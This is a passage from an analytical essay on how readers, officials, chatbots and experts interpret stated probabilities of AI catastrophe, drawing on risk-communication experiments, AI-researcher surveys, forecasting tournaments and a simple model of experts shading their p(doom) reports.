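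Receivers didn't fully correct for the sender's exaggeration, even when they knew what the sender stood to gain. This result and the forecasters' own readings suggest that people adjust for it less than Patt and Schrag supposed, if they adjust at all.

A communicator who fears a false alarm more than a missed disaster has reason to understate the risk. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a red weather warning is expensive and disruptive, so forecasters might choose a lower likelihood when a higher one would trigger one. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic is the same as for inflation. Suppose the chance of a flood could be anything from 20 to 40%. A forecaster who thinks a missed flood is four times as bad as a false alarm should settle on 36%, which is "low" on the Met Office's scale. One who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed flood should settle on 24%, which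 is "very low".

Both forecasters have the same evidence about the same severe event. To tell whether a forecaster overstated or understated the likelihood, a reader needs to know both that the event is severe and what the forecaster stood to lose from each mistake. If Liefgreen and colleagues are right, we would expect forecasters to inflate the likelihood of severe events in most of the matrix but hold back just below the cells that would turn the warning red.

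## How are readers likely to take a statement that an AI catastrophe is unlikely?

No published experiment seems to have tested how the public or officials interpret a stated probability of AI catastrophe, so any answer has to be inferred from research in other fields. That research doesn't settle whether readers will take "unlikely" to mean a higher or lower probability for an AI catastrophe than for an everyday event. It does suggest that probability words are a poor choice for risks below 1%, however severity affects the way readers interpret them.

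Two recent studies are related to this question, but neither measures how readers interpret such a statement. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event gave their own probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The answer options paired words with numbers, such as "unlikely" with 5–20%, so the answers can't show what number people would have given the word on their own. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised them least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. But a person may believe that extinction is quite likely and still not feel moved to act.

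### Pulls in opposite directions

AI has never caused human extinction, which should lower the probability that readers take "unlikely" to mean. But few outcomes could be worse, which should raise it.

Suppose a developer calls both a delayed product launch and human extinction "unlikely". Suppose also that readers take the word by itself to mean 20%, think that 40% of launches are late, and give extinction a base rate of zero because it has never happened. If they average the word's meaning with the base rate, giving the base rate 10% of the weight, they will read "unlikely" as 22% for the delay and 18% for extinction, a gap of four points. If they give the base rate 30% of the weight, the readings are 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 points.

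Severity pushes the other way, but by an uncertain amount. In the comparison of deafness with insomnia, it raised the average reading by eight points, or by about a seventh. Depending on which description carries over to other words, readers would take "unlikely" for extinction, compared with the delay, to mean:

| Effect of severity | Base rate counts for 10% | Base rate counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|
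| Adds eight points | 4 points higher | 4 points lower |
| Raises the reading by a seventh | 1 point lower | 10 points lower |

Wallsten and colleagues found that base rates have little influence on how people interpret low-probability words, so the middle column is probably more accurate. Even in that column, the direction of the effect depends on whether severity adds or multiplies, and nobody has established which it does.

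A reader who thinks of AI catastrophe as another kind of industrial accident might assume a base rate much higher than zero. Extinction is also far worse than any outcome in the experiments. By one account of Weber and Hilton's work, people took a stated probability to mean a lower number once an illness became life-threatening. If that drop was real and continues for outcomes worse than cancer, every figure in the table should be lower.

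Officials may interpret the statement differently from the public. Harris argues that severity raises estimates only when a wrong estimate could lead to a harmful decision. Most people who read that an AI catastrophe is unlikely can do little about it, so on his account severity should hardly affect their estimates. A regulator who can stop a model's release has more reason to estimate high, or low if a needless ban seems the worse mistake. Readers may also correct for the speaker's motives. If they suspect developers of playing the risk down and campaigners of exaggerating it, they may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when a developer says it than when a campaigner does.

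*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people may dismiss low-probability events as unrealistic. An average of readers' interpretations could hide how much they differ. If half of readers took "unlikely" to mean zero and half took it to mean 40%, the average would be an unremarkable 20%, but almost nobody would have understood the writer.

### One phrase for 1 in 200 and 1 in a million

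The climate panel's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a million, although the first is 5,000 times the second. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 40 million at a risk of 1 in 200 and 8,000 at a risk of 1 in a million.

The severity effect is much smaller than this ambiguity. Even if severity raised a reader's interpretation by eight percentage points, from 0.5% to 8.5%, the new figure would be 17 times as high, far short of a factor of 5,000. A writer describing a very small risk therefore gains more by saying how small it is than by trying to correct for severity.

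A new phrase for one in a million probably wouldn't help much, because readers on average take even "impossible" to mean a 7% chance.

The word "unlikely" can cover nearly the whole range of expert opinion. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% for an AI catastrophe, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as 0–33%. By that definition, all four could truthfully call the catastrophe unlikely, although 25% is more than 2,500 times LeCun's figure.

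The same words also cover different ranges of probability in different documents. A probability of 7% is "unlikely" in the Harvard questionnaire but "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. The questionnaire's lowest answer, "very unlikely or impossible", covered everything under 5%, so someone who believed the probability was 4% had to choose the same answer as someone who believed it was one in a million. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%, the boundary between two of the Harvard labels.

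### How prominent statements word the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control much more precisely than it describes its likelihood. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It says that some experts consider this "implausible", while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. The section on loss of control doesn't give a number for either phrase.

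"Sufficiently likely" is a difficult phrase to interpret because it already takes severity into account. Suppose a risk merits attention once its probability p, multiplied by the damage L, exceeds some level t. Then

p × L > t, so p > t / L.

Experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% or at 1 in 100,000 could both honestly call it unlikely but worth attention. If the damage is a thousand times greater, the risk merits attention at a thousandth of the probability. A more severe outcome therefore allows the phrase to describe a lower probability, but the severity effect would lead readers to infer a higher one.

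The wording has also changed since the previous edition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 version, in which some experts thought loss of control "within the next several years" was implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it a "modest-likelihood risk". The corresponding passage in 2026 has only two groups and no time span. Readers comparing the editions can't tell whether the experts who expected loss of control have changed their minds or the writers have merged two groups.

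Other expressions in the 2026 report allow just as wide a range of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Only one of these can happen, so if "plausible" means the same probability each time, that probability can't be above 33%. The word sets no lower limit. They also report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Any probability above zero fits. The phrase may still alarm readers, because it draws attention to the event happening, as Teigen observed of "it is possible".

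The best-known public statement on AI catastrophe, which many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023, does not say how likely one is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement then names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities. Readers who take this comparison to be about likelihood may infer a base rate that the signatories did not intend. Pandemics happen several times a century, so these readers would start with an estimate far above zero.

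Even careful writing on the subject can leave readers unsure how likely a catastrophe is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes likelihood from severity and acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary. It then describes "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which humanity's future could be in peril. Readers learn that the scenarios are hard to rule out, but that is true of both a 1% risk and a 50% risk.

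### Telling people that a severe storm is unlikely

Weather services often have to warn people about severe weather that probably won't happen. The UK Met Office may issue an amber warning either because moderate damage is likely or because severe damage is possible but unlikely, and most people see only the colour. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond when they are also told which reason applies.

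Their 550 participants lived in London or in Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only coloured wind warnings. A second also read a description of the likelihood and impact, and a third read the description and saw the Met Office's risk matrix. Participants rated each warning on sliders from 0 to 100. The average ratings in the second group were:

| Warning | Likelihood of strong wind | Severity of impact | Concern | Trust in the forecast |
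|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber: high likelihood, moderate impact | 59.9 | 55.7 | 51.4 | 62.6 |
| Amber: low likelihood, high impact | 50.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 60.9 |
| Red: high likelihood, high impact | 75.6 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 72.9 |

People rated the warning of an unlikely but severe storm lowest on every measure, including their intention to protect themselves. Those who read the description thought strong wind less likely and were less concerned than those who saw only the colour amber. So people took the low likelihood into account even though the possible damage was severe. If readers treat AI the same way, a statement that a catastrophe is unlikely will reassure them more than it frightens them.

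Oddly, participants expected the high-impact storm to be less severe than the moderate-impact one. They may have misread the warning, but they were asked how severe they expected the storm to be, and someone who thinks severe damage is unlikely can reasonably expect little damage. Readers told that an AI catastrophe is unlikely might likewise picture a smaller disaster than the writer had in mind.

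The table also shows what looks like a severity effect. Two of the warnings gave the same high likelihood, but participants rated strong wind about 16 points more likely when the impact was high than when it was moderate (about ten points in the group that saw the matrix). Severity is not the only explanation, because the colour also changed from amber to red, and a more damaging storm presumably has stronger wind. The same problem affects the 50.7 for the unlikely storm, which seems very high for a low likelihood. Participants were judging the chance of strong wind, which can easily blow without causing severe damage.

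What people intended to do depended mainly on how concerned they were. Once Taylor and colleagues had accounted for concern and trust, how likely people thought the risk was did not help predict whether they intended to act. An AI developer could therefore correct the public's estimate of a risk and see little change in what people do or demand, unless their concern changed too.

### Listing the ways it could happen

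Reports on AI risk usually describe several pathways to catastrophe, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and loss of control. Psychologists have long known that listing the causes of an event makes it seem more likely, probably because each cause is another reminder that it could happen. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that listing causes makes the event seem less likely when each cause comes with its own probability.

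In their first experiment, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that one kind of flea carried the infection, and others that seven kinds did. Some of those told about seven kinds also saw a probability for each, such as 8%, and these added up to 58%. Participants then used a slider without numbers to mark how likely the infection was. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 56.2 for one kind of flea, 61.1 for seven kinds without separate probabilities and 47.9 for seven kinds with them.

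People seem to combine the small numbers more by averaging than by adding, even when they are shown the correct total. In another experiment, some participants read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Others read about the same protein and a second one that caused headaches in a further 0.001%. The second group was given the higher total risk but thought a headache was less likely.

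A developer who gives a separate probability for each route to catastrophe may therefore make a catastrophe seem less likely overall, without misstating anything. Describing the same routes without numbers may make it seem more likely. Neither effect seems to depend much on dread, since Karmarkar and Kupor found no significant difference in its size between good and bad outcomes.

The totals in these experiments ran from 58 to 86%, though, so applying the results to small risks is guesswork. The separate probabilities lowered the rating for the infection by about 15%. If the same proportion applied to a 2% risk of AI catastrophe, the risk would feel like 1.7%, which hardly matters. The slider also had no numbers, so the experiments show a change in how likely the outcome felt, and participants may still have known the total was 58%.

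### When a chatbot reads the report

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise a long report, so a language model may interpret "unlikely" before they do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 they attached to each of 11 probability words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for most of the others. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

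If a model converts an expert's "unlikely" into a percentage, the figure will tend to be higher than the expert meant. A person who reads a model's statement that an outcome is unlikely will tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigns to that word.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four of the smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than if they had answered 50 every time. An error of 4.5 points is small for a forecast of rain, but it could turn a risk of 0.5% into 5%. The models could answer only in whole numbers, so none could have answered 0.5%.

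Nobody seems to have tested whether severity affects the numbers models give. Petridis and colleagues showed models each probability word without an event, so their results can't reveal a severity effect. They describe earlier work in which models gave a probability word a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models rated as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. A model's reading of "an AI catastrophe is unlikely" may therefore depend on what its training has led it to output about AI catastrophe. Models learn from human writing and reproduce other human habits with probability words, so a severity effect would not be surprising.

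The language of the question may also matter. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-4's median probability for "unlikely" differed from people's by ten percentage points, and that the probability it gave for "highly likely" changed by ten points between English and Chinese. GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may be more consistent.

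A chatbot can also add hedges of its own. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, researchers interpreted two models' hedges as people usually would and checked whether the models were right more often when they used more confident words. They generally were, but on a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges were a worse guide to correctness than chance. A "probably" in a chatbot's summary may therefore not come from the original report, and may not mean what a human writer would mean by it.

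### Rewriting the sentence

Suppose a developer has written: "It is very unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe." A clearer version, with invented figures, would be:

> This estimate is for the death of at least one billion people between 2027 and 2050 because AI systems acted outside human control. The probability is between 1 and 10 in 1,000, and the best single estimate is 3 in 1,000.

A numerical range replaces "very unlikely" because readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment came much closer to the intended meaning when they saw a range beside the words. The range has a lower limit because "less than 10 in 1,000" would also include one in a million.

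The figures all have the same denominator, and "3 in 1,000" avoids the 1-in-X format, which raised people's estimates by about ten points in Clelland and Haigh's experiment. The smallest risk they tested was about 1%, so the benefit for smaller risks is an extrapolation. The figures are also round. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise, so "2.7 in 1,000" would suggest that the risk is known more precisely than it is.

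The case for stating dates is mostly arithmetic. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 3 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2050 would become about 9 in 1,000 by the end of 2100. A reader who thought the 3 in 1,000 covered the period to 2100 would therefore underestimate the yearly risk by a factor of three. Survey evidence is less direct. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some versions of a question about extinction specified the next 100 years and others gave no time limit. The share of researchers who put the chance above 10% varied from 41 to 51% between versions, but the versions also named different causes, so the time span may not explain the difference.

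"Catastrophe" could mean anything from a long power cut to extinction, so the outcome should be defined. Defining it in a separate sentence should also stop readers from confusing the chance that AI escapes control with the chance that a billion people die as a result. This may not remove the severity effect, which appeared among Liefgreen and colleagues' forecasters even though severity had its own column.

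The new version leaves out the individual pathways. Regulators will want them, with their probabilities, but Karmarkar and Kupor's results suggest putting them in a later table, away from the total probability. The new version also leaves out the word "unlikely", so that a chatbot has only a number to copy. It would be easy to test whether chatbots keep the number in a summary or turn it back into "very unlikely".

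## Does severity distort experts' p(doom) estimates?

Nobody knows whether experts overstate the probability of an AI catastrophe because it would be so severe. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same AI event with more and less severe consequences, and no published survey seems to have done this.

Severity could affect a p(doom) estimate in three ways. Experts may picture different outcomes when they read the question. They may shade their answers, reporting a higher or lower number than they believe because one kind of mistake seems worse than the other. Or they may report what they believe, and other people may misread the number. Surveys provide good evidence that wording changes experts' answers, and there are clear examples of people misreading the results. The evidence for shading comes almost entirely from other fields.

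### What counts as doom

Some of the disagreement over p(doom) may come from different definitions of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that the word can mean human extinction, an existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Suppose two experts both see a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, and another 12% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. One could give a p(doom) of 3% by counting only extinction, while the other gives 15% by counting both outcomes.

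The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such outcomes since 2016. In 2023 it gave each of its 2,778 respondents one of three questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the wordings and the medians:

| What the researchers judged | Median |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
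| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups should have held similar views on average, so the wording probably caused the difference, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. If many researchers choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, even a slight change in their views could double the median.

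This isn't a severity effect, because all three questions describe an equally bad outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, had already shown that wording affects experts' forecasts of AI milestones, a subject with no obvious connection to severity. Researchers gave inconsistent answers depending on whether they were asked for the year by which a milestone had a given probability or for its probability by a given year.

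AI Impacts also asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example, and again got a median of 5%. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of that 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other dangers, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those than about extinction. A journalist who reports a "5% risk of extinction" may therefore be describing a worse outcome than many respondents had in mind.

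Panels from 2026 define the outcome by deaths or financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds and read each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

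These thresholds differ greatly in severity, though they equate a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per life. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so five such years of losses would exceed $100 billion. An expert who thought mainly about money was judging a much milder outcome than one who thought about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

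The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, surveyed its own panel in May and June 2026. Its median estimates are shown here beside the Delphi study's highest average:

| Outcome | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | 62% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe, as Saeri and colleagues define it | by 2030 | 21.5% |
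| An AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progress is rapid | by 2050 | 5% |
| The same catastrophe, if AI progress is slow | by 2050 | 1% |

Experts gave lower estimates for worse outcomes, as they should, since any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 50 people. Severity could still have inflated their estimates for the worst outcomes, which might otherwise have been even lower. We can't tell from the table because each outcome is a different event.

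Estimates of p(doom) depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. Rapid progress raises the estimated probability of the worst catastrophe fivefold, both by 2050 and by 2100, when it goes from 2% to 10%. People who state a p(doom) without saying how fast they expect AI to improve leave out an assumption that could matter more than any bias.

### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The format of the answer can change an estimate much more than the definition of the outcome does. The best-known example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) debated threats to humanity for four months. The median specialist put the probability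 of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, first in percentages. In a follow-up, graduates from the same sample read ten examples of probabilities and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were:

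| Outcome by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Extinction is equally severe in both columns, so severity can't explain the gap. The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, and the examples may have mattered more. People who had just read about lightning and presidents could judge where extinction belonged on that list, while people answering in percentages may have considered only whole numbers from 0 to 100. Giving one group the ten examples as percentages and another group the same examples as odds could separate the two effects.

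The most likely explanation is that most of the graduates had no number in mind. They thought extinction was very unlikely and used the questionnaire's scale to say so. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether severity raised their 2% above some truer figure.

Experts may have firmer views. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed 0.0001%, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The graduates' answers weaken this argument, because their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave estimates similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. If people give up a careless 5% once they think about it, those estimates should have been lower. It also isn't obvious that 1 in 30 million is the better estimate, since examples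 of tiny probabilities can bias an answer downwards.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison with AI experts. Even if their estimates fell only a hundredfold, a median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

### Reporting more than you believe

An expert with a definite belief may still report a different probability. If missing a catastrophe seems much worse than raising a false alarm, the expert has the same reason to err on the high side as a patient interpreting a doctor's "slight chance". A simple model illustrates how far the reported number might exceed the belief, but it isn't evidence about real experts.

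Let p be the probability the expert believes and q the probability they report. If the catastrophe happens, the expert suffers a penalty of w(1 − q)² for having reported too little. If it doesn't happen, the penalty for having reported too much is q². The weight w states how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to raise a false alarm. The expected penalty is

w·p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The best report is the one at which a small change in q no longer reduces the penalty:

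w·p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which gives q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Suppose the expert believes 5% and thinks a missed catastrophe is five times as bad as a false alarm. Then q = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95), or about 21%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, w is 1 and the formula reduces to q = p, so the expert does best by being honest. For other beliefs, the formula gives these reports:

| Belief | False alarm five times as bad (w = 1/5) | Equally bad (w = 1) | Missed catastrophe five times as bad (w = 5) |
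|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% |

In effect, the expert multiplies the odds by w. For small probabilities, this is nearly the same as multiplying the probability by w, so shading would matter even for an expert who believes the probability is 0.1%.

Shading alone could hardly explain why experts disagree so much. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If both groups believed the same number, the concerned group's w would have to be about 330 times the sceptics', so it's much more plausible that their beliefs differ.

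An expert can also have a good reason for a higher estimate that looks like shading. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The possibility of a flaw adds ten in a million, so the overall risk is about 11 times the calculated one. This calculation doesn't depend on how many people would die, and an expert who makes it is reporting an honest belief.

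### Why nobody can pay for accuracy about extinction

Researchers normally encourage honest forecasts by rewarding accuracy. A common method, which corresponds to w = 1 in the model, pays forecasters less as their squared error grows.

This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the reward or collect it. The expert gets money only if humanity survives, so the penalty for reporting too low a probability disappears. That is the same as setting w to zero in the formula, which gives q = 0. An expert who cared only about the reward should report 0%, whatever they believed.

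Paying in advance doesn't help much. A sceptic could give a worried expert $100 now and ask for it back with interest in 2050 if humanity still exists. At 4% a year, the repayment would be $256 if neither saw any risk, and about $270 if both believed in a 5% risk of extinction. The $14 difference could easily reflect the expert's need for cash.

In another method, called reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict each other's judgments, which researchers can check immediately. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends it for questions of this kind. But the method rewards forecasters for predicting what their colleagues will report, so if the colleagues all skew their answers, the best prediction includes that skew.

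Forecasters' records on smaller events could also help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to check tournament predictions about disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons by 2030, and to see whether accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term risks. A good record on outbreaks shows skill, but not that a forecaster reports extinction risks honestly, because overstating and understating those risks may have very different consequences for them.

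### Is there any sign of shading?

The most suggestive result comes from the tournament, where Karger and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Shading would produce this pattern, since exaggerating is less risky when nobody will check the answer for decades.

Karger and colleagues prefer the explanation that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they don't expect to be proved wrong. If so, the forecasters believed their numbers. They may also have had a simpler reason that involves no bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should give low estimates for the near future and high ones for later.

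AI Impacts has some evidence against one form of shading. Critics have long suspected that its survey results exaggerate the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If campaigners had inflated the median, it should fall when AI Impacts leaves out people with a strong interest in the subject. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. This doesn't rule out shading by everyone, but people who have barely considered an issue seem unlikely to answer strategically.

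Harris found that severity raises estimates only when someone can still act on them. If that also holds for experts, they should shade their estimates upwards more when their answers have more influence. A public statement by a famous scientist might influence a government, but one anonymous survey answer among 2,778 hardly will. So if experts do shade upwards, their public estimates should be higher than their anonymous ones, unless something else discourages them from giving a high number in public.

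### Fear of seeming alarmist

Professional consequences may well discourage experts from giving high estimates. An academic who predicts extinction may lose the respect of colleagues, and an employee of an AI company may annoy the employer. For these people, a false alarm could be a worse mistake than a missed warning. If w is one fifth, an expert who believes the probability is 5% reports about 1%.

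There is little evidence on how often severity distorts experts' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that AI researchers may give low estimates partly because people who think the field is very dangerous are less likely to enter it. That would lower survey estimates even if every respondent answered honestly.

The same article raises the possibility that people also feel pressure to give higher estimates. At the Harvard event, 89 people answered before and after a talk by a speaker who believes that AI threatens extinction. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The organisers acknowledge that some people may have felt such pressure, although the poll was anonymous. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none gave a higher answer after the talk and two gave a lower one, but ten people are too few to show much.

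These pressures can cancel out within one person. An expert might think a missed catastrophe is five times as bad for the world as a false alarm, but expect a false alarm to be five times as bad for their career as a missed catastrophe. If both considerations carry equal weight, w is 1 and the expert reports the probability they believe. A survey records only q, so it can't show whether an answer of 5% comes from an expert who believes 5%, one who believes 1% but fears missing a catastrophe, or one who believes 21% but fears raising a false alarm.

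### What experts disagree about

Differences in how experts think AI works probably explain more of their disagreement than differences in how they weigh mistakes. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and others seeing it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

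The two groups also differed in what they knew. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. People may also read that research because they already worry about AI. Reading a short article in the middle of the survey hardly changed anyone's views.

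About 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

Field didn't ask experts for numerical probabilities or how bad they thought each mistake would be, so the survey can't measure whether severity distorts their estimates. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Only about one in ten of the experts who replied worked on AI safety, and most of those had taken part in the same fellowship.

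### When other people repeat the number

Even an honest, carefully defined estimate can change meaning when someone else reports it. For example, people generally see a percentage as less risky than the same probability written as a frequency, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). An expert who says "5%" may therefore sound more worried in an article that says "1 in 20".

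Readers can also mistake what a number measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a figure of 23% as though it were the probability that AI would make rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of their panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, as comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe. Journalists with little time to check a survey can certainly make the same kind of mistake.

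Someone who wants a more alarming figure from the AI Impacts survey can cite the mean instead of the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question, more than three times the median of 5%. A minority of very high estimates pulls the mean up. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%, so neither figure describes a consensus.

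Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls. A person who asks several chatbots for a p(doom) could mistakenly conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

The Delphi study's main result is also easy to misread. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

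1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%,

but only if the risks were independent. If they all depended on the same underlying event, the total could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask about the total and that the catastrophes are probably related. A reader who misses the warning could attribute to the experts a prediction more than eight times as high as one consistent with their answers.

These misreadings can all happen when the outcome isn't severe, but severity could add to them. In the Ebola experiment, severity raised people's estimates of a stated risk.

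### Asking about evidence and ignorance separately

Lohn thinks a single probability hides too much, because an expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any at all. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calls C the Belief in a catastrophe, and calls 1 − N its Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open. The probability depends only on the evidence:

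p = C / (C + N).

Two very different experts can then have the same p(doom):

| [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. The expert in the second row has almost no evidence either way, and so can rule out almost nothing. A government might respond to the first by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research.

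Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe despite their 250-fold difference in probability. The sceptical group's 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much remains unknown.

The proposal has several weaknesses, and Lohn admits some of them. Experts have had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, and they would still be putting numbers on something that may be unknowable. The results also depend heavily on how an analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they assign the remaining percentage to not knowing, but only about 3 or 4%, depending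 on the combination rule, if they assign it to no catastrophe happening.

Lohn's formula for p leaves out ignorance, so the second expert, who has almost no evidence, gets a precise-looking 25%. Another reasonable rule would split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The first expert's probability would stay at 25%, but the second's would rise to 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The two experts in the example therefore share a p(doom) only under Lohn's rule.

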